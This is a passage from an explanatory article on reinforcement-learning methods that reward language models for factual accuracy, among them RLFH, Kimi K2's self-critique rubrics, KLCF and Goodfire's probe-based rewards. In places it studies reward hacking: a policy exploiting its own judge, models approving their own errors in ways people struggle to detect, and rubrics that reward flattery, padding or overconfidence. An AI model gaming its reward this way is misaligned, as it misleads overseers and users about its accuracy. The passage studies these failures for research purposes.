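| Qwen, biographies | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 46.7% → 52.3% | 73% → 59% |

Llama's result on HotpotQA is the best of the six because the model made more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones. The biography results are also encouraging, since neither model had trained on biographies. Qwen mostly became more cautious. Its incorrect claims per biography fell by a third and its correct ones by a sixth, and it declined to write 41% of the biographies, up from 27%. Part of its gain in accuracy may therefore come from declining to write about the people it had the least information about.

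A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the tests by checking claims against Wikipedia. On answers from three older systems, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.92, 0.91 and 0.74, and its average for each system differed from the human average by 4 to 10 percentage points. A policy that had only learned to exploit mistakes in its own judging would have scored lower with this grader, although both models might miss the same errors.

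The researchers also trained Llama with their own version of Tian and colleagues' method, using the 72-billion-parameter model as the fact-checker. Training with DPO raised accuracy on biographies from 48.7% to 50.6%. A variant that used only supervised fine-tuning reached 54.1%, but its biographies averaged 5.7 correct claims, compared with 17.3 for RLFH.

Much of RLFH's advantage seems to come from attaching rewards to individual claims. With all the rewards combined into one number at the end of the answer, training raised Llama's average accuracy on the three tests from 63.9% to 64.7%. With one reward per sentence it reached 66.9%, and with one per claim, 68.6%. Qwen started at 63.8% and reached 65.1%, 65.5% and 66.8% respectively. A penalty on "Tartu" identifies the mistake at once, whereas after a single low score for the whole answer, the policy needs many other answers to learn whether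 the town, the mosses or the field guide was wrong.

### Whether it matters who judges

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with fixed judges to find out whether the policy was a good choice of judge. The table gives average accuracy on the three tests.

| Judge | Qwen policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fixed | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| The other model in the study, fixed | 66.6% | 67.9% |
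| The policy's starting version, fixed | 66.8% | 67.5% |
| The policy itself, changing as it trains | 66.8% | 68.6% |

Updating the judge made no difference to Qwen's average. It raised Llama's by 1.1 points, a small gap on tests of this size, and Llama did better on biographies with the frozen judge (57.5% against 55.8%). The clearest benefit of updating the judge was that Llama kept more of its content, giving 6.2 correct claims per HotpotQA answer compared with 3.4 under the frozen judge. Accuracy on HotpotQA was also nearly four points higher, which suggests that the extra claims were not due to the judge becoming more lenient.

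All these judges were small models, none much stronger than the policies. The experiment therefore suggests that a model with access to Wikipedia can judge its own claims about as well as another model of its size can. It does not show how much a far better judge would help.

Wen and colleagues also did not track the judge's accuracy during training. *StraTA* (2026) tracked it for a different kind of self-judging, in which an agent identifies the faulty steps in its own attempt at a task. The agent's accuracy, measured against GPT-5.5's verdicts, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. A judge can thus improve while the policy trains, but in *StraTA* the self-judgement had only a small weight beside a reliable reward for the outcome of the task.

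In RLFH, the model judges its answers against the Wikipedia passages. RLFH's developers still warn that a model could approve its own errors, in a cycle that people would find hard to detect. Without any reference, self-judging can collapse, with the model approving more of its answers even though they are no more accurate.

### Kimi K2: ranking its own answers against rubrics

Kimi K2 is a much larger model, with about a trillion parameters, and its developer, Moonshot, wanted to improve far more than its accuracy. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot used automatic checks wherever it could, such as known answers for mathematics and test programs for code. For open-ended requests, such as creative writing or general questions, it used what it calls a self-critique rubric reward, which is meant to encourage factuality along with helpfulness, creativity, depth of reasoning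 and safety.

Moonshot first gave K2 some ability to judge by including preference data in its supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt. K2 in the role of critic then compares them two at a time against a set of rubrics, which are written criteria for a good answer, and ranks them. The report doesn't explain how the ranking becomes a number, but the training loss shows what happens to that number afterwards:

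$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the $K$ answers to the prompt $x$. The logarithm measures how much more likely an answer is under the policy $\pi_\theta$ than under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the earlier version that generated it, and $\tau$ limits how much the policy changes. The loss is smallest when the policy has made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

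Only differences within the group count, so a critic that became more lenient toward every answer would not change K2's training. It would change RLFH's, because the judge there labels each claim separately. But ranking does not penalize a factual error that every answer shares. If all of K2's biographies of Marsk gave Tartu as her birthplace, the error would not affect their order. In RLFH, each of those biographies would lose 2.64 points for it.

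Moonshot published three core rubrics, none of which requires the critic to check whether a claim is true. "Clarity and relevance" requires a concise answer that addresses what the user wants. "Conversational fluency and engagement" covers tone, coherence and the sensible use of follow-up questions. Despite its name, "Objective and grounded interaction" concerns flattery and comments about the conversation itself.

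Two further rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, or explain why it is a good answer. Without the second rule, the policy might learn to add such explanations to get higher scores from the critic. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular prompts. The company did not publish these, but some may include facts to check.

As the critic, K2 must apply some of the rubrics but can weigh the others against its own judgment of what makes a good answer.

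### Keeping the critic accurate

To keep the critic from drifting, Moonshot continually updated it with K2's answers to tasks that have checkable solutions. For example, if K2 writes four solutions to an equation and a program finds that two are correct, the critic can learn to rank those two higher. As K2 improves, its mistakes become less obvious, which gives the critic harder examples to learn from. Moonshot expects this training to improve the critic's judgement of open-ended answers too.

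That expectation is reasonable for an argument or a plan, which the critic can work through much as it would a mathematical solution. It is less convincing for facts, because a critic that never learned where Marsk was born can't work it out, however careful it is. Skill at judging also doesn't always carry over to new material, as Anthropic's 2022 experiments with trivia and story completion showed. Moonshot did not publish the critic's accuracy on factual questions before or after these updates.

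### A separate judge for unsupported claims

Moonshot trained a separate model to judge faithfulness to a supplied text, rather than relying on the self-critique. This model read an answer sentence by sentence to find factual claims that nothing in the context supports, and its verdicts served as a reward during reinforcement learning. In the summary of the library notice, it should flag the sentence stating that the repairs will cost £200,000. GPT-4's loop targeted the same kind of error, but it ran before reinforcement learning began, and the model that wrote the answer also checked it. Moonshot doesn't specify which model it started from to build its faithfulness judge.

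K2 did very well on tests of faithfulness. The first three rows of this table measure how closely an answer follows a supplied text, and SimpleQA measures recall of obscure facts. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 88.5 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
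| HHEM (summaries) | 98.9 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| FaithJudge (answers from retrieved text) | 92.6 | 83.4 | 75.7 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 93.2 |
| SimpleQA | 31.0 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 42.3 | 23.3 |

Other companies' models graded the three faithfulness tests, so K2's scores did not come from grading its own answers. But the method behind FACTS Grounding inspired Moonshot's faithfulness judge, which may have given K2 an advantage on that test. K2's lead over the two other open models was smaller on HHEM but still clear.

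These scores don't show how much the self-critique reduced factual errors, because the models differ in their pre-training data, size and fine-tuning, and Moonshot published no version of K2 trained without the self-critique reward or without the faithfulness judge. If either caused the strong results on supplied texts, it was more likely the faithfulness judge, which Moonshot trained for that purpose.

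There is no sign that K2's later training, taken as a whole, improved its accuracy on facts about the world. The base model answered 35.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the finished model answered 31.0%. The comparison is rough because the base model had five worked examples in its prompt. The finished model may also have declined more questions instead of guessing, but Moonshot did not report how many of the remaining responses were wrong and how many were refusals.

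### A reward for sounding sure

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favor confident answers even when the matter is uncertain. The rubrics discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", which the critic often treats as padding, and reward a single clear answer when a user asks for an explanation or a recommendation. As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty.

This side effect is particularly awkward for a method meant to encourage factuality. Suppose K2 writes two biographies of Marsk. Both give Tartu as her birthplace, but the second adds that sources may differ or that the model isn't sure. The second is more honest if K2 is unsure, but the rubrics give the critic a reason to prefer the first. RLFH also gives little credit for a hedge, but it penalizes the false birthplace itself. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* suggests that future versions could treat uncertainty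 with more care.

Moonshot's next major report, the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), describes extending self-critique to more kinds of work. The reward models write out their evaluations and score chat answers, code, web searches and finished documents. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics for different situations to make reward hacking harder. The report lists the values these models apply, including helpfulness, relevance, appropriate detail, attractive presentation and strict obedience to instructions. Factual accuracy is not on the list, although automatic checks still reward correct results on some tasks. Kimi K2.5 got 36.9% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, close to GPT-5.2's 38.9% but far below Gemini 3 Pro's 72.1%.

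### Grad2Reward: a frozen judge with a detailed rubric

In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge throughout training, so that its standards would stay the same. They argue that models are often better at recognizing a good answer than at writing one, and that when that is true, a model can learn from its own judgments without a stronger judge.

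Each prompt comes with its own list of criteria, and each criterion has a weight. The judge reads the answer and returns "True" or "False" for every criterion. Grad2Reward then estimates which tokens led to the verdict. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method calculates how much the log-probability of the verdict would change if those numbers changed slightly, and uses this to approximate each token's contribution:

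$$b_t = \mathbf{g}_t^{\top}\mathbf{e}_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}, \qquad r_t = \alpha_t\, r$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to it, and $r$ is the reward for meeting the criterion. The temperature $\tau$, unrelated to the $\tau$ in K2's loss, controls how sharply the reward concentrates on a few tokens. For a three-token answer with contributions of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 would give the tokens about 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward. RLFH reaches a similar result by having the judge list the claims and then locating them in the text. Grad2Reward needs no list of claims, but its shares are always positive, so even a token that counted against the verdict receives a little of the reward.

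The researchers trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, and a larger model graded the tests. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9, compared with 65.9 when trained with one reward for the whole answer and 67.0 when trained with RuscaRL, an earlier method that also uses rubrics. The smallest model scored higher than its RuscaRL-trained version by 3.8 points on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and by 1.1 points on ResearchQA. A small model's own judgments were therefore good enough to train on, at least when a rubric guided them.

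These scores count the criteria that an answer satisfies, not its true claims. If a criterion for Marsk's biography were "States where she was born", the sentence with Tartu could satisfy it, and the false town would probably receive much of the reward. If the criterion were "States that she was born in Pärnu", the frozen judge could reject Tartu from the rubric alone, because whoever wrote it had already looked up the answer. A false claim that no criterion covers, such as an invented prize, would not directly lower the policy's reward.

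## KLCF: rewarding a model for stating what it already knows

A rubric rewards an answer for what it includes, but may miss false claims that the answer adds. Factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, does not penalize leaving out true claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF), by researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, combines the two kinds of reward. It rewards a model for stating facts that its base version could already produce and for avoiding claims that are probably false. KLCF does all its searching before training begins, while researchers at Meta worked on the same problem with live web searches.

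### Reasoning models that got more facts wrong

Meta researchers first released *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) in August 2025 and later revised it. They compared two reasoning models with two similar models that answer directly, using six sets of questions that call for long answers, and checked each claim with Google Search. On average, the evidence supported 55.0% of claims from DeepSeek-V3 but only 44.7% from DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. The figures were 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ 32B. When GPT-4o judged overall quality, it still chose the reasoning models' answers more often, in 55% of comparisons for R1 and 68% for QwQ.

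The pattern also appears on short questions. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that 53.0% of DeepSeek-V3's answers on TruthfulQA were truthful, compared with 45.2% of R1's. In 200 questions from another test that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning.

But thinking before answering doesn't have to cause errors. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, but only 11–12% when they thought first. Chen and colleagues suspect that reasoning models' factual errors come from their training, which usually rewards correct mathematics and working code. The gap between stored and recalled facts suggests that a reward could make a model more accurate without teaching it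 anything new, which is the premise of KLCF.

### Meta's reward: precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about factual questions. They first fine-tuned it on its own most accurate answers to 3,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with others to the same prompt, as Kimi K2's training does. The reward for an answer is

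$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, w$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that the search results support. The value of $w$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term rewards precision, so on its own it could favor an answer that makes only a few safe claims. Adding 1 to $T$ avoids division by zero and also lowers the reward for very short answers, since one correct claim scores 0.5 while nine score 0.9.

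The second term rewards detail, with each further correct claim worth less than the one before. This reduces the incentive to be brief but encourages padding. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The third term discourages such digressions, because a judge should prefer an answer that stays on the subject. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that training started from, so the model assesses the relevance of its own answers, while its claims are checked against search results. The relevance term couldn't replace the other terms, because a fluent, made-up answer can still be relevant.

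This table gives averages over the six question sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
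| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In many earlier studies, rewarding precision made answers less detailed. Here, rewarding precision alone cut the total number of claims per answer from about 46 to 40, but the number of supported claims rose. Some of these had little to do with the question, and GPT-4o rated the answers lower. Adding the detail term raised precision further but made this problem worse. Adding the relevance term instead lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone, but brought the win rate above 50%. Chen and colleagues chose this version, without the detail term, as their main model.

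The relevance term discourages digressions but doesn't rule them out. With $\mu = 0.1$, winning the comparison adds as much reward as ten percentage points of precision, so a digression still gets a higher reward if its precision is more than ten points higher.

The researchers also trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision. It reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. All these results depend on automatic judges, because the researchers could not afford to have people check the long answers.

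### How KLCF does its checking in advance

A reward based on search has to check every new answer while training waits. KLCF checks the base model's answers once, before training. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, Baidu's researchers prepared the rewards in four steps:

1. The base model answers each of about 13,000 questions eight times, with enough randomness that the drafts differ.
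2. A fine-tuned model extracts the atomic claims from all eight drafts.
3. For each claim, a search finds ten passages in a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, labels the claim supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.
4. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant details, become a checklist for the question. Supported and refuted claims also become training examples for a truthfulness model, which learns to score a claim without seeing any passages.

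The checklists had 11 items on average. The larger model classified 80% of roughly 693,000 claims as supported and 4% as refuted. The claims it could not classify either way, about one in six, were not used for the checklists or the truthfulness model.

The truthfulness model is a tuned copy of the base model, and most of its ability to judge claims comes from what the base model had already learned. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the tuned model was right 83.5% of the time. The base model was right 81.0% of the time with a few examples in its prompt and 64.5% without them.

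During reinforcement learning, another fine-tuned model compares each new answer with the checklist, and the truthfulness model scores the answer's claims, both without a search. Computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward based on FActScore, and the whole step was 5.4 times faster. The preparation took about 20 hours, but the faster steps would save that much time after roughly 80 steps, and developers can reuse the results.

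Chen and colleagues, however, cut the time to check an answer using search from about two minutes to under five seconds by running many operations at once. Their system used 32 graphics processors for the fact-checking models and still depended on an outside search service.

### The reward for one answer

The checklist provides two scores and the truthfulness model provides a third:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{c}{c+d+m} \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{c}{c+d} \qquad R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

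Here $c$ is the number of checklist items that the answer states correctly, $d$ the number it contradicts and $m$ the number it leaves out. The answer contains $n$ claims, and $s_i$ is the truthfulness model's score for the $i$th, from 0 to 1. With the weights that worked best, the full reward is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{recall}} + \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{precision}} + \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{quality}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

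A small reward model supplies the quality score to keep the text readable. The length penalty begins at 850 tokens and reaches −1 at 2,048, and a badly formatted answer loses one point. An answer with no claims gets zero for all three factual scores, so the model can't earn factual reward by refusing to answer.

Suppose the question is about an invented botanist, Elin Marsk. The checklist has five items, shown here with the truthfulness model's scores: she was a botanist (0.95), was born in Pärnu (0.60), was born in 1911 (0.90), studied mosses (0.85), and published a field guide in 1954 (0.80). The model gives 0.40 to the false claim that she was born in Tartu and 0.30 to a claim about an invented science prize. The last column of this table shows the factual part of the reward, without the quality score and the penalties.

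| Claims in the answer | Recall | Precision | Truthfulness | Factual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist, Tartu, 1911, mosses, prize | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Botanist | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Botanist, 1911, mosses | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| All five checklist items | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| All five checklist items, prize | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The complete and correct answer earns the highest reward. If only truthfulness counted, the best answer would be just that Marsk was a botanist. The checklist alone would not penalize the invented prize, because none of its items mentions prizes.

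Changing Tartu to Pärnu in the first answer would raise its factual reward from 0.68 to 0.81, and most of the gain would come from the checklist. KLCF can also reward a correct answer that the base model seldom gives. If each draft had a 35% chance of naming Pärnu, at least one of the eight would name it about 97% of the time, and one is enough to put the town on the checklist.

### What KLCF achieved

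The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from the base model. LongWiki is a set of questions about Wikipedia topics, and its recall score compares the number of supported claims in an answer with a target of 32. The win rate comes from another set of questions, LongFact. GPT-4.1 compared the accuracy and completeness of each trained model's answers with those of the base model's answers.

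| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 47.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| KLCF | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the most accurate answers, but with far fewer supported claims. Using the checklist reward alone slightly lowered precision on LongWiki, yet GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting answers 95% of the time, so the win rate is poor evidence of accuracy. KLCF improved on the base model on every measure. A version of SELF-EVAL, which rewards the probability a model assigns to a claim being true, raised FActScore to 52.0% but cut recall on LongFact from 61% to 23%.

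KLCF also worked on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, raising FActScore by 18 and 19 points. It did not always improve accuracy more than a reward based on outside evidence. On a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the FActScore reward raised FActScore from 48.7% to 57.6%, while KLCF raised it to 55.7%. But KLCF's answers covered much more, with a LongFact recall of 67% compared with 41%.

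Adding KLCF to a finished assistant would bring smaller gains than the large ones seen with the base models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, already had a FActScore of 61.1%. Adding KLCF raised this to 65.0% and raised LongFact recall from 41% to 69%, so the main benefit was fuller answers.

The FActScore test is also closely tied to the training data, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct used the same copy of Wikipedia to label the training claims and later to judge the policy's answers. If Qwen regularly misreads some kind of passage, the truthfulness model may learn the mistake and the test won't reveal it. LongWiki uses a different collection of evidence but the same judge.

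### Rewarding reasoning steps that agree

KLCF scores only the final answer, although a false step in the reasoning can make that answer wrong. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model makes such a mistake about something it knows. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 2,500 problems and had a much larger model find the error in each failed attempt. If the error was factual, the larger model turned it into a separate question. The small model answered that question correctly in about two-thirds of all failures. Only about a ninth of all failures came from facts it didn't know.

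The researchers' method adds a reward for consistency to GRPO. The policy attempts each problem eight times, then judges whether every step in one attempt agrees with the other seven. Step $k$ of attempt $i$ scores

$$q_{i,k} = \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j\, v_{i,k,j}$$

where $v_{i,k,j}$ is 1 if attempt $j$ supports the step, −1 if it contradicts the step, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha_j$ is 0.8 if attempt $j$ reached the known correct answer and 0.2 if it did not. If four successful attempts contradict a step and three failed ones support it, the step scores −2.6. Training then adjusts the weight of each step by up to 20%, so that steps with more support do better than others in the same attempt.

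After training, errors on facts the model knew fell from 22.8% of attempts to 16.9%, while errors from missing knowledge fell only from 3.8% to 3.2%. Ordinary GRPO may account for much of the improvement, because these figures compare the trained model with the untrained one. On TruthfulQA, ordinary GRPO raised the model's score from 45.9% to 54.5%, and the consistency reward added less than one point.

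Agreement among a model's answers is also weaker evidence of correctness when the model reasons. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), warns that such agreement offers "no independent guarantee of correctness". Giving more weight to successful attempts helps, but it requires problems with known answers, and an attempt can reach the right answer despite a false step.

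Li and Ng used outside evidence for the same purpose. Their method compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. If a sentence contradicts the passages, training makes the model less likely to write it, even when the final answer is right. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct both ways, the evidence-based method did better on HaluEval, a test of spotting false answers (73.4% against 71.1%), and worse on TruthfulQA (49.1% against 55.3%).

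### Coverage rubrics

KLCF's checklists contain only facts that the base model produced. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, instead had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash write a list of required and optional points for each question. Required points earn up to 80% of the coverage score, and optional ones count only after the answer covers all the required ones. The best-balanced reward was

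$$r = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,w$$

where $C$ is the coverage score and $w$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. $G$ is 1 only if every factual sentence has support, either from a supplied document or from general knowledge. The table shows how three of the rewards affected Qwen3-4B, averaged over four tests.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
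|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Rewarding support led the model to say less. In early runs with another model, answers shrank within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones. Rewarding coverage alone more than doubled the length of answers and produced far more answers with errors. Combining the two rewards improved both support and coverage over the original model, but lost most of the gain in support that came from rewarding support alone.

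*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with coverage rewards in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on medical questions. Rewarding rubric coverage alone nearly quadrupled the length of the model's answers. The share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and GPT-5.4 preferred the new answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

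To fix this, they reward the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and coverage $C$, $2PC/(P+C)$, which is low if either is low. An answer with 90% precision and 10% coverage scores 0.18, compared with 0.50 under an ordinary average. With this reward, precision rose to 53.2% and the win rate to 68.0%. Coverage was 32.5%, down from 35.7% when only coverage was rewarded.

Even a balanced reward usually makes a model somewhat less accurate than rewarding precision alone. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) tested the harmonic mean on customer support agents. The agents addressed more of what customers wanted and passed fewer cases to human staff, but they also made more unsupported claims.

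### Errors the model already has

KLCF can add a fact to a checklist only if the base model states it in at least one draft. Suppose all eight drafts gave Marsk's birthplace as Tartu. The Wikipedia check would reject the claim, and the checklist would have no birthplace. The truthfulness model would learn from this example that Tartu is wrong, so training would encourage the policy to leave the town out, but not to name Pärnu instead.

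Without the Wikipedia check, Tartu would go on the checklist, and the policy would earn a reward for repeating it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that treating the base model's knowledge as a guide to truth can reinforce its mistakes, and relies on the Wikipedia labels to limit this. But these labels cover only the claims in the drafts. When the policy makes a new claim during training, the truthfulness model has to judge it without looking it up, and may make the same mistake as the policy.

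The consistency reward doesn't check facts against an encyclopedia. If all eight attempts rely on the same false fact, they support one another, and only a wrong final answer can reveal the error. A live search, as in Meta's method, can expose a false claim however often the model repeats it, but it can't be used to reward the name Pärnu until the policy writes it.

Rubrics from stronger models can require facts that the policy never learned. If a rubric requires Marsk's birthplace and the policy doesn't know it, the coverage score encourages it to guess, much as fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can encourage a model to make things up. Wang and colleagues' support score should discourage guessing, but because it is all or nothing, another guess doesn't lower the score of an answer that already contains an error. On biographies written from memory, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported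 sentence fell from about 10% to zero after training with the combined reward.

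## Features as rewards: reading errors from the model's internal activations

KLCF fine-tunes a copy of the base model to score claims. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its scores from numbers that an unmodified copy of the model computes as it processes the text. The researchers, who work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used these scores to train Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to correct or withdraw its own false claims.

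### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called the token's activations. Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, and the model uses the last layer's activations to predict the next token. The activations at "1954" in a biography depend on all the text up to that point, so they can hold information about the person as well as the year.

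A probe learns from labelled examples to estimate something from these numbers, such as the chance that a claim is false. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations, the probe learns the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. With activations of 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8, and $b = -0.5$, the sum is 1.0 and the probability is 73%. Claims usually span several tokens, so most of the probes in *Features as Rewards* also learn how much each token should count.

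Researchers had already used activations to detect false statements after a model wrote them and to steer a model towards true ones as it wrote. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes this earlier work but, like Prasad and colleagues, uses internal signals as a reward during training.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, offers some possible reasons why a model would write a claim when its own activations suggest the claim is false. The model also has to write fiction, so it may not treat a request as a test of accurate recall. Its earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident inventions. Or the computation that detects the error may have little influence on the words the model produces.

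### One false date, from detection to reward

Suppose Gemma writes a biography of the invented botanist Elin Marsk and states that she published a field guide in 1961, when the right year is 1954. Training then has four stages:

1. One probe marks the tokens that belong to each factual claim, including "1961". Another estimates the chance that the claim is unsupported. If it returns at least 70%, the claim can go on to the next stage.
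2. A separate prompt tells the policy that the date may be wrong and asks it to keep, retract or correct the claim. The policy writes 32 responses.
3. A third probe scores the corrections and a fourth scores the retractions. Each estimates the chance that the response properly deals with the error.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy by comparing each response's reward with the average for that claim.

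Throughout training, all four probes use activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. The frozen copy also checks the form of each response, such as whether it is readable and specific, but not whether the new date is correct.

A correction's reward is normally its probe score $s$. Retractions are easier to learn, so they earn less:

$$r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\,(s - \lambda)$$

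The researchers limit $s-\lambda$ to between 0.1 and 0.95. The penalty $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises whenever more than 40% of the responses are retractions. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and invented probe scores, five responses to the false date might earn these rewards:

| Response | Probe score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 1961 to 1954 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Changes 1961 to 1958 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Withdraws the year 1961 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
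| Withdraws "some of that" without mentioning the date | Not used | 0 |
| Announces a correction but repeats 1961 | Not used | 0 |

The average is 0.31, so training would favor the right year and the specific retraction, and discourage 1958. An unreadable response would earn −0.2.

If the probe could not tell 1954 from 1958 and gave both 0.40, retracting would be the best choice, though this depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.4$, retracting would earn only 0.33, so the policy would earn more by guessing a year. The 40% target does not depend on how many of the right answers the model knows, so a model that knows few of them could be pushed towards guessing.

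### Where the outside knowledge enters

The probes were trained on error labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with access to web search. Gemma first wrote roughly 77,000 detailed answers. Gemini then extracted nearly five million claims from them and checked each one twice. It found 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported. The rest lacked enough evidence or got conflicting verdicts.

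Gemma then responded to each of the 1.1 million unsupported claims, and Gemini graded about 660,000 of the resulting corrections and retractions. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing. These grades trained the two reward probes, after which reinforcement learning needed neither Gemini nor a search.

On held-out examples labelled by Gemini, the probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 94%, and the other three had 88%. These high figures don't show that Gemma's activations represented which claims were false. A probe could learn from Gemini's labels that publication dates of obscure books are often wrong, and flag the date 1961 for that reason alone.

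Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's written judgement. They sampled up to 256 responses to each flagged claim from untrained Gemma, then selected one using either the probes or Gemma's own written scores from 1 to 10. A single response resolved about 17% of the errors that the first two probes had caught. Choosing among 256 raised this to 34% with the probes, but only to 22% with Gemma's written scores. The activations therefore contained useful information that the written scores did not capture, although the comparison favors the probes because they were trained on Gemini's grades and the written judge was not. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the policy hallucinate more.

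### How much came from training

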